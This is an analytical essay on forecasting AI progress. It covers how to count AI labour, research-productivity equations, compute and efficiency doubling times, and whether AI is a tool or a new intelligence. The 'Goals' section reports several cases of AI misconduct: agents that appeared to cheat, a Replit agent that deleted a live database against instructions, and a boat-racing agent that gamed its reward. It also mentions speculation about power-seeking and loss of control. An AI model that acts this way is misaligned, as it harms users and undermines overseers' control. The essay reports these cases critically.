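Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses. In one sentence, he wrote both that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that this country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Fifty million copies do the thinking of 500 million people at ten times human speed, but at 200 times they do the thinking of ten billion, more than the world's population. The lower speed may allow for time spent waiting on the outside world, which Amodei had earlier named as a limit, but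 a forecaster who uses the image has to choose a speed.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed can also count the same chips twice. A chip can usually run many copies slowly or a few quickly, so a data centre that can run 50 million copies, or some copies at a hundred times human speed, may not be able to do both at once. Copies of one model also share the same training, whereas 50 million human geniuses would each have had their own education, although Amodei suggests that developers could train groups of copies for particular tasks.

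Pooling what the copies learn on the job would reduce this problem. But no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet, as Wiblin notes in his summary of an interview with Ord.

### AI labour

One measure does add up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run by multiplying its compute by the efficiency of its software and dividing by what one copy originally needed. If a data centre has a million units of compute and a copy needs ten, it can run 100,000 copies. If engineers find a way to run the same model on five units, it can run 200,000. Ord writes this as

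L = C × A

where L is AI labour, C is compute and A is efficiency.

AI labour is an extensive quantity on a ratio scale, as Altman's doubling requires. It is extensive because amounts of it add up, so two data centres running 100,000 copies each run 200,000 in total. It is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, when no copies are running. One copy running at ten times the speed counts as ten copies, so the total is the same whether the compute is used for more copies or faster ones.

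This convenient approach works only if the level of intelligence stays fixed. Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. Every worker could be exactly as clever at the end as at the beginning. He thinks the model may still give a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably include improving both efficiency and intelligence.

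Counting a better model as several worse ones would convert a higher level into labour as well. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if research depended only on a total of this kind, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. A large enough crowd of students would produce more code and experiments than Radford, but they might never have the ideas that make experiments worth doing.

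So the total is only useful with a description of the worker, as in "ten million copies that can each do what GPT-4 could do." Without that description, "ten million units of intelligence" is not a quantity of anything.

### The penalty for working in parallel

Ten million workers don't do ten million times as much research as one. Economists describe the shortfall with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

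speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the state of the technology and δ is a constant. The exponent β reflects how progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the penalty for working in parallel, which economists call stepping on toes. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's results and have to coordinate.

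With λ = 1 there is no penalty. With λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers, and a million copies progress only 1,000 times as fast as one copy. With λ = 0.75, a million copies progress about 32,000 times as fast as one. A moderate disagreement about the exponent therefore matters more than whether a company can run one million copies or ten million.

Very simple behaviour can produce a square root. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who act at random moments. A researcher who already knows everything known so far makes a discovery, while one who has fallen behind spends the turn catching up. After each discovery, only the discoverer is up to date, and the others catch up one by one until someone who is up to date gets another turn and makes the next discovery.

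The number of turns this takes follows the same mathematics as the birthday problem, the problem of finding how many people have to enter a room before two share a birthday. With 100 researchers, it takes about 12 turns on average. With 10,000, it takes about 125. The larger community takes 100 times as many turns per day but needs ten times as many for each discovery, so it advances only ten times as fast. Researchers in this model lose most of the benefit of their numbers to reading, even though they never duplicate a discovery or argue in meetings. The same work cites Chu and Evans, who found slower progress per person in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields.

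AI copies might escape this version of the penalty. Bostrom expected that at least some digital minds could share memories. If every copy learned of every discovery immediately, progress in the model would be proportional to the number of copies. But copies could also duplicate each other's work more than people do, because identical minds given the same problem tend to try the same thing first.

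Adding copies could even make each one more productive. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they benefit a little from each other's work. Each of a million copies would then contribute twice as much as each of a thousand. He adds that any interference between researchers could easily cancel this gain.

History doesn't settle the value of λ. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, which would put λ near zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, which is an effect of β. One of them, a physicist, gave the example of graphene, a sheet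 of carbon one atom thick. The first paper required wiring up a flake, but within a few years a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets and then destroying the surface they sat on.

Both explanations fit the record, and the commenter used his own unpublished data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that accurate estimates are hard to obtain even though Jones's equation is simple. Tadepalli notes that growth data can identify λ only jointly with the other exponents. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore an assumption, and anyone who uses it should also test other values.

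The penalty also helps decide whether a labour explosion can happen. If AI does all the research on its own efficiency, we can replace L in Jones's equation with C × A:

speed of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of compute, the percentage growth rate of efficiency then rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent if β = 0.4 and lowers it by about 7 per cent if β = 0.6.

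### What groups have achieved

Evidence from real groups is patchy, and little of it measures how performance changes with group size. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat "the world" in a single game. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), four world-class players suggested moves for the world team, and tens of thousands of participants analysed them and voted.

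*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the game to argue that a higher level can be worth a vast number of extra people. The game shows that tens of thousands of weaker players need not beat one stronger player. But it is a single game, and voting on moves is only one way to organise a crowd. The result also doesn't show how much the crowd gained from its size, because we don't know how the four advisers would have done without the voters.

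The psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a group equivalent of *g* in a study published in *Science* in 2010. They gave various tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This "collective intelligence" was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's feelings and how evenly they took turns in conversation.

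Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking didn't help. We can't learn much from this dispute about adding up intelligence, because both sides compare groups of roughly the same size. A factor that explains why one group of four does better than another can't be used to predict what a group of four million would do.

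In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of AI team, giving them the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

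Those losses are larger than any in Jones's equation, where an extra researcher may add little but never reduces the total. They come partly from the fixed token budget, since agents that use tokens to talk to each other have fewer left for the task. A company with plenty of compute could avoid that part. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead model with several assistants scored 90 per cent higher than a single model on its internal test of research questions. It also reported that such teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents.

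These results fit Bostrom's distinction. Adding people or copies helps when the work can be divided among them, and a single exponent for all research is at best an average over work that ranges from easy to divide to hardly divisible.

### Testing the 18-month doubling

If the stock of machine intelligence means AI labour, its doubling time follows from the doubling times of compute and efficiency. Because the two multiply, their doublings add. Suppose compute doubles every 10 months, which is 1.2 doublings a year, and efficiency doubles every 8 months, which is 1.5 doublings a year. AI labour then goes through 2.7 doublings a year, or one every 4.4 months. The general formula is

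1 / T = 1 / T₁ + 1 / T₂

where T₁ and T₂ are the separate doubling times and T is the combined one.

Compute is the better-measured part. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's installed AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months.

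Growth has probably slowed since. Epoch AI now finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every 9 months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is for new chips only, but growth in the total stock tends towards it. Suppose the stock rose from 100 to 300 in 2025, an addition of 200. With 2.5-fold growth, 500 would be added in 2026, bringing the stock to 800, or 2.7 times its previous level. Another 1,250 would be added in 2027, making the stock 2.6 times larger again. A doubling time of 9 months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the total stock over the next few years if the trend holds. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

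Estimates of efficiency vary much more. Some are based on the price of a fixed level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and that less than three years later a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about 4 cents, a 500-fold fall. Epoch AI found that such prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

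Falling prices overstate gains in efficiency, however, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Cheaper chips already help the stock of compute grow, so counting them as efficiency would count them twice. A small model can also match an older, larger one on a benchmark without matching it elsewhere.

Tadepalli uses an estimate that excludes hardware improvements. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because this estimate comes from few models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training. The combined estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

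The table shows how quickly AI labour doubles under these estimates if compute doubles every 9 months.

| Estimate of efficiency | Efficiency doubles every | AI labour doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| No gain in efficiency | never | 9 months |
| Tadepalli, low | 20 months | 6.2 months |
| Tadepalli, central | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Tadepalli, high | 4.1 months | 2.8 months |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.6 months | 2.6 months |

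The last row is based on a tenfold gain in efficiency a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines this with 2.5-fold annual growth in compute for running models to claim that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. With Tadepalli's central estimate, it would grow about sixfold a year.

All of these doubling times are much shorter than 18 months, so on this measure Altman's proposed law was too slow for machines. Even with λ = 0.5, AI labour that doubles every 4.5 months would double the speed of research every 9 months, if nothing else held research back and ideas didn't get harder to find. The penalty would have to be as severe as λ = 0.25 for research speed to take 18 months to double.

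However, AI labour describes what companies could run at a fixed level, not what they do run. When a better model comes out, customers mostly move to it, and it may need more compute per copy. If each copy needs four times as much compute, the same chips can run only a quarter as many copies. The number of copies in use can therefore grow slowly, or even fall, while AI labour at last year's level doubles several times.

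### Adding people to the total

Altman's sentence was about all the intelligence there is, and most of it may still be human. Suppose all human thinking counts as 100 and all AI thinking as 1, and that AI thinking doubles every year while the human total stays the same. In the first year, the combined total rises from 101 to 102, about 1 per cent. AI thinking equals the human total after about 6.6 years, when the combined total is 200. A year later, the combined total is 300.

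The total therefore doesn't double on a steady schedule. Its growth rate is AI's growth rate multiplied by AI's share of the total. It reaches the pace of one doubling every 18 months when AI's share equals AI's doubling time divided by 18 months. That share is two thirds if AI doubles every 12 months, and one quarter if AI doubles every 4.5 months. Once AI's share passes that level, the total grows faster than Altman's law and approaches AI's own rate. The total could keep doubling every 18 months only if AI also doubled every 18 months.

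The starting ratio of 100 to 1 is made up, as is every other ratio in use. Any such ratio requires a way to convert between human and machine thinking. But because growth is exponential, an error in the ratio shifts the date of parity fairly little. With yearly doubling, parity would come 3.3 years later if AI started at 0.1 instead of 1, and 3.3 years earlier if it started at 10. With a doubling every 4.5 months, a tenfold error shifts the date by only 15 months.

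This makes it possible to test Altman's suggestion that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. If AI labour doubled every 4.5 months, it would grow 256-fold in the 36 months from the start of 2026. To match the world's eight billion people by the end, it would have had to equal the thinking of about 31 million people at the start, or about two people for each of 15 million H100 equivalents. If only compute grew, doubling every 9 months, the increase would be 16-fold, and each chip would have had to match about 33 people at the start.

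Whether a chip at the start of 2026 matched two people depends on the work. It could replace many more than two people translating routine letters, but nobody running a kindergarten. Averaging over all kinds of thinking requires a weight for each kind, and the choice of weights can easily change the answer by far more than a factor of ten.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids part of this problem by considering only research. It measures AI's contribution by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to replace it. AI reaches parity when its contribution equals the effect of doubling the number of human researchers. This measure is usable as an exchange rate because one can at least imagine an experiment that would establish it. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, so almost any plausible growth in AI labour would take it past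 parity before long, though how soon depends on the starting point, which can't be worked out from growth rates alone.

Even within research, human and machine labour can't always be added together. Tadepalli treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. The two kinds of labour add up only if the share of tasks AI can do is at least as large as AI's share of the total labour. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as people do, for example, it must be able to do at least 90 per cent of the tasks.

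If AI can do only half of the tasks, the combined AI and human labour is worth about 4.2 times the human labour alone, not ten times, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. An unlimited number of copies would raise that to only about 5.9 times, because people would still have to do the other half. Beyond that point, research speeds up only if AI learns to do more kinds of task. Anyone who adds AI labour to human labour is therefore assuming that AI can do nearly everything people can, which is a claim about its level.

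### The literal universe

Even Kurzweil, who thinks intelligence could saturate the universe, doesn't expect it to become infinite. Ord quotes him saying it is hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Physics limits how fast a computer can run. In a 2000 paper in *Nature*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to usable energy, could carry out at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, because a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. An H100 carries out about 10¹⁵, and 15 million of them about 1.5 × 10²². If this total doubled every 18 months, the world's AI chips would together reach Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram after about 140 years.

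That leaves a great deal of room for more operations, but operations don't measure intelligence any more than tokens do. Most of the universe will also be out of reach for a long time. Ord notes that our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond the solar system would be "slow and cubic", because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled.

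Cubic growth can't keep up with a fixed doubling time. A sphere's radius has to grow by 26 per cent for its volume to double. If civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would take about 19 months to double after the first six years, and 26 years to double after the first century.

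## Deciding whether to treat AI as a new intelligence or as a tool

Adding AI thinking to human thinking assumes that the two belong in one total. Nobody includes pocket calculators in that total, although they do far more arithmetic than people, because we regard their arithmetic as work people do with a tool. On the *tool view*, AI is a technology that people use, like earlier ones, so it doesn't belong in the total either. On the *new-intelligence view*, building AI creates a new kind of intelligence.

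The choice matters to forecasters mainly because it suggests which past events to compare AI with. Forecasters who treat AI as a tool might compare it with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked and stayed under human control. Those who treat it as a new intelligence might compare it with the arrival of human beings, which went badly for most other large animals.

Altman uses both descriptions in one passage of *Three Observations*. He loosely defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields. He places it after electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet, and calls it "just another tool in this ever-taller scaffolding of human progress". In the next sentence, he writes that in another sense it is hard not to say "this time it's different". He then asks readers to imagine a million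 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as junior co-workers, and later calls AGI the biggest lever ever on human willfulness. Unlike a lever, a co-worker can finish a job unsupervised.

### The case for a new intelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition compares machines with people on every intellectual activity, so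 it doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training an AI system with rewards), thinks AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

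Sutton describes this as a move from an age of replication to an age of design. He says parents can make new intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, but engineers will understand the minds they build and can therefore change them faster and in more ways. This is a poor description of today's language models, which even their developers don't fully understand. But language models aren't the successors Sutton has in mind. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, he considers them a dead end that lacks substantive goals. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, though nobody has a scale for measuring that fraction. He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, so his argument does little to predict what chatbots will do next year.

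The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the new-intelligence view to current AI. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that AI is an agent and not just another tool. He said the owner of a knife decides whether to make a salad or kill someone with it, but AI is like a knife that makes this choice itself (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*). In August he told The Economist that people could lose control of AI as early as 2028 (reprinted in InoSMI, *ИИ нас победит*, 2026).

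Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case in an October 2025 speech, which he published in his newsletter as *Import AI 431*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His main reason was that developers grow these systems more than they build them. He also said that larger systems increasingly show signs of knowing what they are, and compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer.

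Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in a 2024 TED talk that AI is best understood as something like a new digital species, though he asked the audience not to take this too literally. A year later he argued in an essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He worried that AI that merely seemed conscious would lead people to campaign for its rights. This later position is about what companies should build, so it doesn't imply that he expects AI to be less capable. *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), his conversation with Harari in The Humanist Review, is still about a future of "vastly greater intelligence".

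Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that intelligence is essentially prediction, which both living things and AI models do. He sees the history of life as a series of mergers in which separate organisms became parts of something larger, and AI as part of the next merger. The new intelligence would then consist of people and machines together, so his view is closer to treating AI as a tool than talk of a new species suggests.

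Elon Musk has said several times that the biological share of all intelligence is shrinking and will eventually be very small. A share, like Sutton's quarter, requires a total, so Musk's claim depends on a way of adding human and machine intelligence together. The claims by Good, Harari and Clark don't need one.

### The case for a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most influential version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they reduce their thesis to the claim that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI capability from its effects on society. Both benefits and risks, they argue, come about when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop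 it.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the path from AI research to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the product to make simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. For example, a model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell, and factories had to reorganise before they benefited much from electric motors.

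Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), consider intelligence a slippery concept and break it down into capability and power. Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings. People have far more of it than they did 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so better AI should also make its users more capable. They therefore expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

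*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares AI with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for example, sums up information about harvests, factories and customers' wishes that a buyer doesn't need to know. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, as well as the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

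This comparison differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's, because Farrell and colleagues think such technologies have markedly different effects from steam or electricity. They don't expect the effects to be small, since print played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They accept that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, but they don't think developers can build one by making current models larger. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need that claim, because adoption could be slow even if AI were an agent.

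Colin Ashruf, an independent adviser, takes the tool view furthest in Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026). He calls AI "a tool, a thing", compares it to a mechanical calculator, and writes that AI reproduces but does not create.

### Intelligence as the source of tools

The first argument for the new-intelligence view is that intelligence produced every tool, so it can't be just another one. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, asks where the two think technology came from, if not from intelligence. Earlier technologies helped people act on their ideas, but AI can come up with some of the ideas itself. If so, AI should be compared with inventors rather than with any one invention, and the decades that electricity took to spread may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

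Intelligence was necessary for technology, but it wasn't enough. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years and has had steam engines for only about 300. For most of that time, people with brains much like ours lacked the knowledge, instruments and trade that later inventors could build on. This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about where power comes from. But it is less reassuring about AI, because developers train AI models on much of the knowledge that early humans lacked.

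Mathematics is a good test of the argument because a proof needs no factory, customers or licence. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and shapes can be arranged. Other AI systems have produced proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. These results are new knowledge, so Ashruf is wrong that AI only reproduces existing knowledge.

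Farrell and colleagues can explain the proofs more easily. They suggested that large models might reveal unprecedented connections within human knowledge. A proof that combines methods from distant fields would be an example. But human mathematicians also combine methods they learned from others, so this explanation doesn't distinguish a model from a mathematician.

The proofs clearly favour the new-intelligence view for work that is mainly thinking. They are weaker evidence about drug development or engineering, where someone also has to run a trial or build a prototype, and it can take years to test even a very good idea.

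### Goals

Harari's knife is alarming because it seems to have aims. Farrell and colleagues answer that large models simply sample and generate text, while people can revise their picture of the world and design new goals. That description of the models was reasonable for a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but it fits agents less well, because they can plan steps, check the results and try something else when a step fails.

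For forecasting, we can say a system pursues a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions to reach the same result. This definition leaves open whether the system wants anything. Clark likewise said after his speech that his case doesn't depend on whether AI is sentient.

By this definition, some agents now pursue goals for a long time. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised several things about the announcement. Google had advertised a single prompt, but the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google also hadn't released the code or reported checking whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. The five researchers still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without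 getting stuck or confused.

Google also disclosed that the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Its staff then added safeguards and started again. Other agents have directly violated their instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything.

Clark's favourite case dates from 2016, when he and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, described an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to collect points by driving in circles and hitting the same target repeatedly. It crashed into walls and caught fire on every lap, and never finished the race.

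The evidence favours Harari's description over Ashruf's, because a calculator can make errors but can't look for a forbidden way to reach an answer. The evidence doesn't show that AI has purposes of its own, because people set the score in the boat race and the task in Google's project, and the agents only found ways to pursue these aims that nobody had intended.

Sutton's last step, in which the most intelligent things gain power, also requires a reason for AI to seek power. A common one is that power is useful for almost any task. In an example from *AI is not normal technology*, someone asks for a coffee and the AI starts a coffee business to provide it. Such reasoning could make a harmless request dangerous, but an agent that cheats on a programming project is still far from reasoning this way.

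This gap shouldn't much reassure someone who classes AI as a social technology. Companies are social technologies too, and they pursue profit, sometimes break the law to get it, and can escape their founders' control. Even if AI is more like a bureaucracy than a creature, it may not do what people tell it to.

### AI that improves AI

Tools have long helped people make better tools. Machinists used lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers use computers to design the next computer chips. But Good's argument requires a machine that can do all of the design work. In a lecture published in May 2026 as *Import AI 458*, Clark compares this to a 3D printer that can print a finer print head for itself without any outside technology.

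The last bit of human work makes a large difference to how fast research can go. Suppose people's decisions and checks take up a tenth of the time in a research project. If AI does everything else instantly, the project goes ten times faster, but better AI can't speed it up any further while people still work at the old speed. If AI takes over the decisions and checks as well, that limit disappears.

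Clark's account of Anthropic suggests that the human share of the work is shrinking but hasn't disappeared. Its model Claude writes most of the company's code, and some of Clark's colleagues no longer write any. In one experiment, a single person ran a team of nine AI research agents but still set some of the initial research directions. Employees now spend more of their time checking AI's output, and Clark adds that people are often what slows the agents down.

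Clark has an interest in making his company's product sound impressive, but METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before also supports his view. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. The changes at Anthropic make that claim harder to defend.

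But Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI system. Anthropic's experience provides little evidence about this. A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast can't make hospitals change their procedures or courts change their rules twice as fast. So far, the evidence favours the new-intelligence view on the speed of AI research, but doesn't show how much the rest of the economy will speed up as a result.

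### Workers and tasks

The fourth argument for the new-intelligence view is that AI could take over an accountant's whole job because it can learn every part of it. Spreadsheets took over much of the arithmetic but couldn't do the rest.

Narayanan answers that jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI automates tasks. His main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified capability, so perhaps a job is more than its tasks.

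The journalist Derek Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. He also quotes Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate". Even at Anthropic, where AI has probably changed work more than almost anywhere, people have mostly moved from writing code to managing and checking it. Narayanan predicted this shift, although Clark says Anthropic also expects to hire different numbers of people for some teams. On this argument, the evidence still favours the tool view.

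Employment can't show whether the remaining people improve the results, though. *AI is not normal technology* complains that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with "human + AI", so every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. The complaint is fair, but chess suggests a way to test the combination. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that a person with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone. Around 2013, the human partner stopped helping. In other kinds of work, we can likewise test whether a person helps by comparing AI alone with AI and a person together.

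Narayanan expects most work to be unlike chess, where people are limited by how much they can calculate and computers calculate well. In writing, he thinks, the limits come from the task itself, and in medical research they come from knowledge that nobody has yet. These are sensible categories, but it is hard to know in advance which one a task belongs in. The limit in predicting protein structures, for example, seemed to come from the task but was a human one. According to *AI is not normal technology*, people's predictions had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90.

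People can also keep a job after they have stopped contributing to it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether that is normal. The British monarch still gives formal assent to every Act of Parliament but in practice doesn't decide what it contains. If executives end up in that position, employment statistics will support the tool view even though AI makes the decisions.

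### Three questions in one phrase

Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports that Sutton described the goal of AI research as understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. Used this way, "creating intelligence" combines a claim about what AI is, a suggestion that more intelligence is good, and a prediction. "Normal technology" has the same problem, since Narayanan and Kapoor use it to describe AI, predict its future and advise people on how to treat it.

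Whether people think of AI as a mind or a tool affects how they test and regulate it. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that researchers who think of a model as an individual mind find it natural to give it an IQ test. People who thought of it as a library would have no reason to do so. Nadella has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks, a comparison that also wouldn't work if AI were seen as a library. Governments might regulate AI much like medical devices if they see it as a tool, but limit its computing power if they see it as an agent that could turn against people.

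These are good reasons to care about the classification, but the classification isn't a forecast. Two people can disagree about whether AI is a tool or a new intelligence and still expect the same number of translators to have jobs in 2030. If Crane is right that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, no experiment could settle their disagreement.

Whether more intelligence is good is a separate question. *Experience beats knowledge*, from NUS News, reports that Sutton has called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" and the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. He was more careful with Patel and allowed that succession could have bad outcomes. He said we can choose to regard AI as our offspring and be proud of it, or to be horrified.

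Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. If we knew that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we wouldn't want to hand power to them just because they were human. He wants to know what kind of change is coming before he welcomes it. This seems right, and it applies to intelligence too, because an intelligent being with terrible aims would be worse than a stupid one with the same aims. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't help Sutton's case, because inevitable things can be bad, as death is.

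According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks that it might be fitting to regard some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. A forecaster can agree or disagree with these views without changing any predicted dates.

Only claims about what *will happen* are forecasts, and many of them are too vague to be scored. Sutton's prediction of succession has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong. It would also come true whether AI replaced people or people improved themselves with AI, which are two very different futures. Harari gives a year for the loss of control, but a forecaster would still have to decide what counts as losing it. A country whose army can't switch off its own AI system would presumably qualify, but a company that follows its AI's advice because the advice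 is usually good might not.

### Where the views predict different things

Both sides expect AI to keep improving and to change society profoundly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to move towards their view because a new model is disappointing, or away from it because of a breakthrough. Model releases are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two views. More useful evidence comes later, when people start using the models.

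In a May 2026 lecture, Clark predicted that a team of people and AI will make a discovery in April 2027 that later wins a Nobel Prize. He also predicted that autonomous companies will have revenues of tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that AI systems will be able to design their own successors autonomously by December 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will be pretty much like 2025.

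Some of Clark's predictions fit both views. Scientists have won Nobel Prizes with the help of microscopes and particle accelerators, so a prize for work done with AI would also fit the tool view. Successful companies that nobody runs would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason for the forecasting prediction is that good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the part of the future that nobody could predict from the available information. No forecaster, however intelligent, can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

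*AI is not normal technology* replies that we can't tell from our position how random the world is. It also cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who only ruled out a meaningful lead for AI. A test of their prediction therefore needs to specify how large a lead counts as meaningful and which tools the human team may use.

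The table lists some measurable differences. Where neither side has made an explicit prediction, it gives the one that follows most naturally from their arguments.

| What to measure | New-intelligence view | Tool view |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work by AI alone, compared with AI and a person | The person stops helping in more and more fields, as in chess | The person keeps helping in most fields |
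| Accuracy of election forecasts | AI takes a clear lead over trained teams | Trained teams with simple tools stay close |
| Time from a new capability to widespread use | Gets much shorter, as AI does more of the work of adoption | Stays long, because organisations and laws change slowly |
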